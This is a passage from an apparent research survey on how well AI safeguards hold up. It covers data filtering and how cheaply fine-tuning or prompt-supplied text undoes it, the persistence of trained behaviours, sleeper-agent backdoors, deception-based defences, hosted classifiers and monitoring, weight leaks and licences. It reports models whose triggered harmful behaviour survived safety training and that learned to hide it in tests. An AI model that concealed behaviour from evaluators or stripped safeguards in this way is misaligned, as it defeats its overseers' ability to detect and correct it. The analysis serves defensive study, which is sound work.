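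However, the developer needs labelled data too. O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list and trained their classifier with the same WMDP papers they used in the attack. The installation–removal ratio therefore depends heavily on who has to pay for this data. The table assumes $4 per chip-hour for the filtering run and $50 for one attack. It counts the full $200,000 as the cost of the data, which is probably too high because that money also paid for test questions and other subjects.

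| Who pays for the data | Installation cost I | Removal cost R, at least | R/I, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because it is already available | $11,520 | $50 | 0.004 |
| Both sides | $211,520 | $200,050 | 0.95 |
| Only the remover | $11,520 | $200,050 | 17 |

The top row is the most accurate for most published science. The WMDP papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, and registered users can download the finished collection. For truly dangerous material, the remover might face something like the bottom row, because fewer people could find or recognise it. This protection lasts only until someone assembles a good collection and shares it, after which the top row applies to everyone else.

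Filtering also leaves the developer with a collection of the removed documents, which are roughly the ones someone would need to undo the filter's effect. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but withheld the filtered-out text for this reason. Any developer that filters for safety has to either guard the text it removes or delete it.

### Filters that researchers have undone

Other teams have continued until the missing ability returned. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, worked with protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot learns from text. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and filtering has been their preferred safeguard.

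The team trained models of five sizes on about 315 billion tokens each, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They could identify the viral proteins from labels in public databases, so they didn't need to build a classifier. Filtering hurt the larger models most. From the smallest model to the largest, predictions for mutations in viral proteins improved by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with laboratory results. For all other proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved equally.

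Fine-tuning on the withheld proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. The table shows how much fine-tuning it took to match the unfiltered model at predicting hidden parts of viral sequences. The shares of training are calculated from the rule above.

| Model size | Operations needed | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million weights | 0.29–0.44 × 10¹⁸ | 0.10–0.16% |
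| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.33–0.37% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 × 10¹⁸ | 0.25–0.42% |

The largest model needed 12 to 20 chip-hours, which cost between $47 and $79. Larger models learn faster, so Maiwald and colleagues had expected them to recover from less data. But the filter had also left larger models further behind, which outweighed their faster learning. The team checked progress only at intervals and trained each model once, so the ranges are rough.

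At the largest size, these shares are about five to eight times what the *Deep Ignorance* test used. If language models behave the same way, fully undoing the filtering would have cost a few hundred dollars, and that test stopped well short of it. The comparison is loose because protein data differs from text and the two teams measured different abilities.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report a much lower figure in *DETER*. They trained models with up to 1 billion weights on educational web text, after removing the fifth that a classifier ranked as most medical. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens, or a few seconds of training on a modern chip.

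One filter failed after 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning and another withstood 305 million, probably in large part because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the words of a medical paper, and a model can improve at this quickly by picking up the style and vocabulary. Their unfiltered model had learned from web pages and seen little text of this kind, so fine-tuning gave the filtered model practice that the unfiltered one lacked. O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a model could answer questions, which requires learning the facts. The facts matter more for safety, so the 100,000-token result is weak evidence of how long it takes to restore real knowledge.

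### Making the filter harder to undo

Glarou and Jaggi wanted to see whether a developer could get more out of the documents it had removed. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of these documents, which pushes the model away from predicting them. The number of tokens needed for removal rose from 0.10 million to 2.09 million in the largest model:

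| Model size | Filter alone | Filter with suppression | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

This is a good result for about 2 per cent more training steps, and it is encouraging that the effect grows with size. The model's general ability fell only slightly, though it got somewhat worse at biology, the nearest subject to medicine. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 per cent of what the model trained on, so the developer's extra steps take about 200 times as much training as removing the protection does. Unlearning with RMU after training, on the same amount of medical text, increased the training needed to remove the filtered model's protection by only about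 half.

Developers can also filter out single words and phrases instead of whole documents, which is called token filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested both methods on medical content, using models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They report that their largest models needed about 30 times as much computation to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model after document filtering, and more than 7,000 times as much after token filtering. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering also did less damage to the models' ability in biology.

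Such a large slowdown doesn't mean the filtering is equally hard to undo. When Glarou and Jaggi tested token filtering on their largest model, it took 0.23 million tokens to undo, about twice as many as document filtering. Their set-up differed from Rathi and Radford's, who found their own filter ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. Still, a slowdown measures how little a model knows about the subject when training ends, and is a poor guide to how quickly the model can learn it afterwards, when it already knows language and general science.

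O'Brien and colleagues also had an AI model rewrite the biology papers with false content and added these to the training text, hoping that the models would learn wrong facts. The false papers did not make the filtering harder to undo overall, and they often raised scores on the biology questions. The team suspects that text resembling biology helped the models guess the answers.

### Information in the prompt

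A model that has never read about a subject can still use a text about it in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions about summaries of biology papers. Without the summaries, the filtered models answered little better than chance. With the right summary in the prompt, they came close to the unfiltered model.

Filtering the training data protects less as developers connect models to search tools, because a filtered model can then look up what it doesn't know. O'Brien and colleagues reply that somebody with such a tool could search without the model. That is a fair answer if the danger lies in single facts, but it is less convincing if the model helps by combining many sources, planning a procedure or explaining what went wrong.

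Circuit breaking covers part of this gap. Models with both a filter and circuit breaking mostly failed the questions even when the answer was in the prompt, and they resisted prompts with sample questions and answers better than models with a filter alone. The combination did little, if anything, to slow fine-tuning. When the team fine-tuned the models on biology and also supplied the summaries, every combination of safeguards failed, because fine-tuning disables the circuit breaking and the summaries provide the information that the filter kept out of the training data.

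A filtered model's ability to use text supplied to it can even be useful if the model is closed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could filter a model's training data, then connect the model to a database of sensitive biology only for vetted users. The developer could later withdraw the knowledge by disconnecting the database, with no retraining.

### Facts and tendencies

Filtering seems to be much better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models with 1.7 billion weights that another group had trained, one of them on text without toxic and harmful material. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the other to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was considerably easier to sway with a prompt full of harmful examples.

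They suggest that the difference lies in how much a model has to know. A model can't state a precise technical fact unless it has read it or can work it out, and relatively few documents contain that fact. Rudeness or a willingness to go along with any request requires no particular fact, so a model can learn such behaviour from ordinary text or a few examples. Other researchers have argued that a model needs to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it, which would explain why filtering can backfire.

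That worry does not seem to apply to technical subjects. Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions and found that the models with token filtering learned this better than the unfiltered model. A developer can therefore filter a subject and still train the model to decline questions about it.

The filtered subject also has to be separable from related subjects. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering a whole field of science is more durable than filtering a niche topic. They leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attack and defence require largely the same knowledge. They also ask whether a model might work out forbidden facts from permitted ones. The protein experiments show some sign of this. Fine-tuning on laboratory results for non-viral proteins closed 63 per cent of the filtered model's original gap on viral proteins,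 though an unfiltered model with the same fine-tuning was still clearly ahead.

### What companies have reported

Developers say little about their own filters. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that large companies could easily do this work but keep their training methods secret, partly because they fear copyright claims. The results companies have published are modest.

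In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, while scores on general tests, code and prose showed no significant drop. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering removed a third of the model's lead over guessing, which was only 8.7 points before filtering. The team did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

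It is hard to judge a filter in advance. The researchers compared six kinds of classifier on sample documents written by an AI model, and the best was a large model following written instructions. But when they used it to double-check a smaller classifier's choices, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge about weapons than one trained with no filter. The smaller classifier worked better alone. The likely reason is that real web pages differ from the samples.

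OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025, and reused filters from an earlier model to remove hazardous biology in particular. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found a version of filtering ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss. OpenAI also fine-tuned the models extensively to see how dangerous a determined user could make them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that OpenAI didn't report how many examples or training steps it used, so these attacks don't show how much fine-tuning it takes to undo the filtering. Explaining why this filter did worse than the one in *Deep Ignorance* would also require knowing how much text it removed.

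In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training text and the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and promised to publish the model's weights by 4 November.

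Moonshot compared the models on an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

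The cuts to the training data doubled the share of hacking tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released model, K3.1 Pro, was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, K3. Moonshot made it by giving K3 much more training, which added 48 points with the cuts and 57 without them, so filtering prevented about a sixth of the gain. This would be expected if hacking draws mostly on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The filtering may have met its narrow aim, since DeepSeek's model scored higher. The comparison doesn't show how hard the filtering would be to undo, because Moonshot tested both versions as it had trained them, without trying to restore the lost skill. But the gap is so small that anyone who closed it would gain little.

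### The lead author's second thoughts

Kyle O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, had become more pessimistic about filtering by autumn 2026. He wrote that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, because an attacker can fine-tune the model on the missing material or supply it in the prompt. He worried that his paper had been too optimistic and that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. He thought aggressive filtering might work for a while but would not keep working as models improved.

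The paper had reported both weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues claimed resistance, not robustness. They expected enough good data to defeat the filter and hoped only to stop people who lacked such data. They also recommended combining the filter with other safeguards. O'Brien later changed his mind about how much those weaknesses matter. In 2025 he thought a model offered little extra help to somebody who already had the relevant papers or a search tool. A year later he could see from his own work that this was wrong. He knows how to program, yet AI agents that run his experiments around the clock still help him enormously.

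If that is true of dangerous biology as well, a filter protects against a shrinking part of the problem, because it removes certain facts while models become more useful to attackers through general skills that no developer wants to filter out. However, the experiments on both proteins and text suggest that filters take away more from larger models, and anyone trying to undo the filtering still has to find the data. These are reasons for a developer to filter, but they don't justify releasing a model that would be dangerous without the filter.

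### When the developer wants to undo the filter

A developer may also find that its filter removed too much, for instance ordinary medicine along with dangerous biology. It can then train the finished model on the missing documents, if it kept them. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 42 billion tokens from the main training text, assuming the removed documents were of average length. Training on all of them would take about 1,200 chip-hours, or $4,800 at $4 an hour. A small part might be enough, since Maiwald and colleagues restored their models with less than 1.4 billion tokens, although the models became slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins.

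A filter that let too much through is far more expensive to fix. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may discover the failure only at the end of a long training run and have to start again. Retraining one *Deep Ignorance* model would take another 15,632 chip-hours, or about $62,500, and retraining a leading commercial system would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Unlearning would cost less, but it is easily undone. If the developer has already published the weights, retraining won't fix the copies that people have downloaded. Trying the filter on small models first costs much less, and Anthropic's results suggest that testing the classifier alone is not enough.

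A developer can also train two versions of a model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, as Moonshot did for its comparison. It can then undo the filtering at any time by switching to the unfiltered version, but it has to pay for much of the training twice. It also has to keep the unfiltered weights from leaking, because anyone who obtains them will have a model trained on the data the filter removes.

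## Trained behaviours that survive later training

Filtering can keep facts out of a model but does little to shape its behaviour. A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests or stay honest under pressure has to train it to do so, and later training may undo that. Researchers have tried to make behaviours last by building them into pretraining, and have found that a behaviour tied to a secret trigger can be surprisingly persistent.

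### Why models drift back towards pretraining

Refusal training often amounts to a thin wrapper around what a model already does. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general reason why such late additions are easy to lose. They treat a model as a program for compressing text. If the model gives a token the probability p, an efficient code needs

−log₂ p

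bits to store it, so a model that predicts text well also compresses it well. A model has limited capacity, and when it has to compress several collections of text, it does best overall by favouring the largest.

Suppose a model learns from a large pretraining set D₁, a small safety set D₂ and a still smaller set D₃ used for later fine-tuning. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses the first two sets, and let l be the size of D₃ relative to D₂. As D₃ grows, both measures get worse, and Ji and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor,

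dγ₂/dl ≈ k × dγ₁/dl, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|.

With 550 billion tokens of pretraining and 4 billion of post-training, the ratio k is about 140, so the model would lose its fit to the safety data roughly 140 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity because it resembles two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

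The proof assumes a particular statistical distribution of text. It also treats the model as fitted to all three datasets together, so the order of training has no effect, although in practice fine-tuning comes last. The evidence for elasticity therefore comes mostly from experiments.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved a copy after each third of the training. They then trained later copies to imitate earlier ones, and earlier copies to imitate later ones. Imitating an earlier copy gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. On the safety dataset, however, the difference ranged from 17 per cent down to 0.3 per cent, and it may be partly because the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

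In another test, they fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the largest number of safe answers had the best scores at first, but their scores fell fastest and ended up lower than the others'. The decline then levelled off, which fits the idea that the models were returning to their pretrained behaviour. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. If this holds generally, a developer can't make a behaviour durable just by adding more of the same fine-tuning.

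### Building the behaviour into pretraining

If models drift back towards their pretrained behaviour, a developer could try to make the pretrained model itself safer. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 1.7 billion weights. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and added moral lessons based on the same material. They also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages.

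After ordinary safety fine-tuning, all the models resisted nearly every harmful request. The differences appeared when the team fine-tuned them on harmless maths problems:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after maths training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With harmful text rewritten | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
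| With warning tags added | about 8% |

The tags work with a search procedure that drops the half of candidate continuations most likely to produce the tag. Anyone running the weights can leave that procedure out. Maths training also tests for accidental loss, so these figures don't show how well the behaviour would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text. For one model, they added synthetic text amounting to about 1 per cent of the training data, such as stories and news articles in which AI systems have a chance to deceive people or gain power and decide against it. They asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of invented situations. The model without the added text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time, and the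 model with it 9 per cent. On questions for which they had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent.

Much of this advantage survived post-training. Both models went through the same 4 billion tokens of fine-tuning, followed by preference training. When prompted afterwards to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time and the other model 9 per cent.

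The team also fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions. The models kept roughly the behaviour they had after post-training, whereas elasticity would predict a drift back to their pretrained levels. This suggests that the drift depends on what the later training teaches. It doesn't refute Ji and colleagues, whose sharpest tests used data that directly opposed the trained behaviour.

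Installing the behaviour was cheap. The synthetic text cost about $500 per billion tokens, so the 5.5 billion tokens in the full version would cost about $2,750, for a model that cost about $35,000 to train. Adding only 500 million tokens at the end worked nearly as well. After post-training, the rate of bad choices was 15.2 per cent, against 13.2 per cent when the text ran throughout. At the same prices, the shorter version needs about $250 of text and $60 of computing. The models with added text scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

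The benefit may not carry over to more capable models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes training a model the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of the same synthetic text. (Midtraining is a late stage of pretraining that uses a smaller, selected set of text.) After OpenAI trained the model to reason, the synthetic text had a small effect on questions like those of Tice and colleagues. In realistic conversations and tasks, it made no consistent difference whether the text showed AI systems behaving well or badly.

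Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to give a model values of its own from the start. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents, each judging the text by a written set of principles. Their largest models had 3 billion weights and were trained on 500 billion tokens. At that size, models trained with the comments throughout scored 19 percentage points higher on moral dilemmas than models given them only at the end. In a smaller model with less training, the gap was about 4 points.

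These values lasted better than refusals. When the team tampered with the models' internal activity, refusals collapsed in all of them, but those trained with comments throughout still did better on the dilemmas. Fine-tuning on 60,000 chemistry examples raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. It also weakened the values, though the same models stayed ahead. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples prevented most of the damage. The team measured values by the probabilities the models gave to set answers, so it is less certain how the models would act when writing freely.

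These studies differ on when in pretraining to introduce safety interventions. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from a late addition, whereas Minder and colleagues found that late comments helped with refusals but hardly changed values. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) often got the most robust models by starting 20 to 60 per cent of the way through pretraining, especially when robustness was measured after harmless fine-tuning.

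### When the later training pushes the other way

Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on narrowly harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. It did so in every model they tested. The behaviour instilled by the added pretraining text had survived 728 million tokens of harmless training, but the text gave no consistent protection against this harmful training.

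In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured how little opposing data it takes to undo a trained behaviour. They invented a world in which an AI system assigns crews to trading voyages, either by a charter of fairness rules or by price. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about systems that follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both approaches give the same answer. In later tests where the two approaches conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured price over the charter cut that figure to 13 per cent.

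Those 164 examples contained 45,000 or 80,000 tokens (the paper gives both figures), so the text that installed the preference was between about 2,400 and 4,200 times as long as the text that overrode it. This comparison makes the attacker's task look somewhat easier than it was, because the conflicting examples were part of a longer fine-tuning run. Even the whole run, however, used at most about 10 million tokens, a nineteenth of the number used to install the preference.

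The altered model retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. A developer who tested the model only by asking about its principles would miss the change.

Behaviours trained with reinforcement learning may survive later training better. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction, then fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. Its medical answers got worse, though somewhat less than those of a comparison model, and its behaviour on other subjects held up far better. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the protection could come mostly from reinforcement learning in general rather than from rewarding those traits.

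### Behaviour behind a secret trigger

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which describes the best-known case of trained behaviour that outlasted attempts to remove it. They trained models to behave helpfully until a particular signal appeared in the prompt, and then to do something harmful. This kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. The signal, or trigger, could be as ordinary as the current year, an example from *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026).

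According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they hid the behaviour better and looked safe in tests.

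This seems to contradict elasticity, since a small amount of late training lasted. It probably lasted because the safety training never elicited the behaviour. Training changes a model in response to its errors on the examples it sees. If none of the examples contains the trigger, the model already answers them all well, so the training does little to change how it responds to the trigger.

Later work shows that many hidden behaviours are less durable. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean-up fine-tuning cut the success rate of simple triggers to zero in a model with 1.5 billion weights and to below 5 per cent in one with 1 billion. Triggers designed to last kept much higher success rates. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes hidden behaviours in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, some of which nearly vanished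 after one round of renewed safety training while others survived several rounds. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that ordinary fine-tuning can erase a backdoor, weaken it or leave it in place.

Bad behaviour without a trigger is easier to correct, because it shows up in tests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training on a small number of correct examples suppressed emergent misalignment, even when the examples covered a different subject from the data that had caused it.

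The cost of removing a hidden behaviour therefore has two parts,

R = S + T,

where S is the cost of finding inputs that set the behaviour off, and T is the cost of training it away once they are known. T is probably small, as for other fine-tuned behaviours. S can be enormous. Suppose the trigger is one of ten billion possible phrases and each test costs a tenth of a cent. A blind search would cost $5 million on average, while the person who chose the phrase pays nothing. Better search methods would lower that figure, but the researcher Owain Evans, in a podcast interview summarised by Qureshi, is not optimistic that anyone can find a dormant backdoor or work out its trigger.

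### Whether a defender can use the same advantage

Hiding a protective behaviour in an open-weight model in the same way would do little to stop an attacker from finding it and training it away. A safeguard has to work when someone makes a harmful request, so the request is the trigger, and the attacker already knows it. The first refusal reveals the behaviour and gives the attacker an example to train against, so S falls to almost nothing and R is little more than T.

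A developer could train a model to withhold an ability unless the user supplies a secret password. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) uses special tokens to switch a model between kinds of safety behaviour, though the tokens are an open control for the operator rather than a secret password. A password might stop people who can only prompt the model, but someone with the weights could train the model to use the ability without it. This should take little training if the ability is still in the weights, as it is in models trained to refuse in the ordinary way.

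Deception is more useful to a defender. *Fool's Gold* (2026) proposes it as a defence against people who strip safeguards from open-weight models. A tampered model could, for instance, appear to lose its refusals but give subtly wrong answers. The attacker would see no refusal to train against and would have to check the answers, which takes expertise or laboratory work. This would raise S most for novices, who are least able to spot the errors. A specialist could spot them and fine-tune the model on correct material. The wrong answers could also mislead a safety researcher or doctor who had altered the model for legitimate reasons.

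An attacker who can retrain all the weights has a further advantage over the researchers who tried to clean up the sleeper agents. The researchers had to remove a behaviour from every possible input, including ones they would never think to test. The attacker only needs the model to work on the requests they care about, and can ignore hidden behaviour that those requests don't trigger. If the behaviour does interfere, the attacker can keep training on the affected requests or start again from another open model.

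A hidden trigger is more useful to a defender when only the defender has to set it off. A company could use one to check whether a rival's product is a copy of its own model, because the rival wouldn't know which prompt to train against. This check might help enforce a licence, but it wouldn't stop anyone from misusing the copy.

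## Controls the developer keeps: hosted filters, withheld weights, licence terms and promises

A model's refusals and gaps in its knowledge come with its weights, so anyone who downloads the model can try to undo them. Developers also rely on controls outside the weights: filters on their own servers, checks on customers, licence terms and public promises. Undoing these takes almost no technical work, but only certain people can do it.

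### Filters, account checks and monitoring

Anthropic's public history of its safety policy (2026) includes an October 2024 plan to protect its hosted models in four layers. The first is access control, which gives most customers the standard safeguards. Anthropic may adjust these for a partner such as a safety tester, after checking how trustworthy the partner is and what it wants to do. Second, separate AI models called classifiers score each request and answer for signs of danger. The answer classifier updates its score with each token, so it can intervene before the answer is complete. Third, a slower monitoring system examines finished answers, using a cheaper model to pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Finally, staff respond to new jailbreaks by patching the system and retraining the classifiers.

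In May 2025 Anthropic switched on protections of this kind, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), mainly to keep people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the work from inside the company. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the production systems and keep both up to date. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided whom to exempt, and made sure that partner companies hosting the models ran the same filters. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified the effort. Much of this work continues for as long as the service runs.

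Customers can't switch these filters off, and if a customer finds wording that gets past them, Anthropic can try to block that wording for everyone. The developer can turn the filters off immediately, and sometimes has good reason to. In 2026, American and British government evaluators compared the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with that of closed American models. According to TechInformed, they tested the closed models with the hosted safeguards off, while the public versions kept theirs on. Anyone running downloaded weights can leave such filters out.

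### Why release is a one-way step

All these controls depend on the developer keeping the weights to itself. Withholding weights is very easy to undo, since a single upload or theft is enough. Once copies are out, nobody can reliably recover them, however much they spend.

Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people later downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If gpt-oss had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask websites to take down the old one, but it couldn't make anyone replace a copy they already had.

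A recall fails if even one person keeps a copy and shares it. Suppose each of n holders deletes their copy with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that no copy survives is then

qⁿ.

If 10,000 holders each comply independently with a probability of 99.9 per cent, the chance that all of them comply is about 1 in 22,000. The real chance would be lower, because people with harmful plans are the least likely to comply.

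A leak of model weights is as hard to reverse as a deliberate release. Anthropic defends against leaks partly by limiting how fast data can leave its network, which helps because weights are large. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of Kimi K3's weights as 1.56 terabytes. If the limit were one megabyte a second, a thief would need 18 days to copy them, and the company might notice in that time.

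Such measures may not stop a government. In the February post announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Karnofsky sees no plausible way to protect weights from state-backed attackers within about two years, short of a pause in development or a comparable slowdown. For a government, then, removing a closed model's hosted safeguards is as hard as stealing its weights.

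### Releasing in stages

A developer can delay publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible, and use the time to learn how people use the model. It might first give access to a small group of testers, then to customers through a hosted service, and only then publish the weights. Casper and colleagues say a hosted fine-tuning service can be one of these stages. They expect a developer to put few limits on the training data during that stage, because it wants to see how people would misuse the model once they could change it freely. Until the weights are public, the developer can still add safeguards or cancel the release.

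Some intermediate options give users part of the model, or all of it in a form they can't run alone. In a split deployment, some layers run on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's server. The two must communicate for every token, which slows the model down. Attackers have also found it easy to reconstruct the hidden part of small models. With homomorphic encryption, users hold an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted for them. Current systems can handle only tens of millions of weights, about a hundred-thousandth as many as Kimi K3 has. Developers could also make a model run only on particular secured chips.

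Kimi K3 also had a short hosted stage. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* reports that Moonshot offered the model only through its own platform from 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. In preliminary tests, the American and British evaluators gave K3 initial access to a simulated company network with no defenders, and it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. They also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Moonshot still released the weights, as it had promised at launch. A hosted stage reduces risk only if the developer is willing to change its plans in response to what it learns.

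### What model licences restrict

A developer that publishes weights can attach a licence setting out what people may do with them. Responsible-AI licences, known as RAIL, forbid particular harmful uses. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) sorts the restrictions in such licences into 22 clauses, and finds that almost all the licences cover discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Adding the clauses takes the developer little more than a lawyer's time. They don't change how the model works, and a user who ignores them risks only legal trouble.

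These licences spread quickly, but their share later fell. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) found that 0.54 per cent of the model repositories on Hugging Face used an OpenRAIL licence in September 2022. By January 2024, RAIL licences covered 24.0 per cent of the 174,163 repositories that had any licence. When *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) repeated the count, the share had fallen to 12.1 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent for ordinary open-source licences. The three counts may treat unlicensed models differently, so the size of the rise and fall is uncertain.

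The Kimi K3 licence restricts companies that sell access to the model as a hosted service. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. Companies that use K3 only internally need no agreement. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot added this rule with K3. The only special condition in the licence for its predecessor, K2, was that very large commercial products had to display the model's name.

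These terms mainly protect Moonshot's income, but they could also make the model easier to control. Moonshot now has contracts with the large hosts, which can pass restrictions on to their own customers. Databricks, for instance, forbids its customers to use Kimi models or their output to build competing models. Interconnected argues that the American government would find it easier to block such a contract than a free download, which a court might treat as an exempt transfer of information. None of these controls affects a group that runs the weights on its own computers for its own purposes, as someone planning an attack probably would.

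### How the restrictions drop away

Licence terms often disappear as people adapt a model and pass it on. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compares the licence on each adapted model on Hugging Face with the licence on the model it was adapted from. Most changes are from commercial and restrictive licences to looser ones, either permissive licences, which allow almost any use, or copyleft licences, which require adapted versions to stay equally open. The licences can be ranked in a single order that matches the direction of 84 per cent of all the changes. Seven of the eight licences at the restrictive end of that ranking are versions of the Llama, Gemma or OpenRAIL terms.

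*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracks models into finished software, covering 1.6 million models and 140,000 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. When a model was used in an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive licence clauses in 35.5 per cent of cases by releasing their work under permissive terms.

This figure measures lapses in paperwork rather than misuse, and many of the developers were probably careless rather than malicious. Leaving out a clause without permission doesn't normally cancel it in law, but the next user may never learn that it exists. Much of the loss looks fixable. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype program that encodes almost 200 licence clauses, and report that it can resolve 86.4 per cent of the licence conflicts in applications. Such a program helps only if people want to comply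 with the licence.

Enforcement seems to have been rare. Hugging Face's public list of takedown requests from governments and companies had ten entries in November 2023. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes one case in which the site's staff justified a removal by citing the underlying project's licence. Such a removal stops new downloads from that site but doesn't affect existing copies. Violations may become easier to find, because researchers have developed statistical tests of whether one model descends from another. But these tests require access to the suspect model, which someone using it privately won't provide.

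### Anthropic's promise to pause

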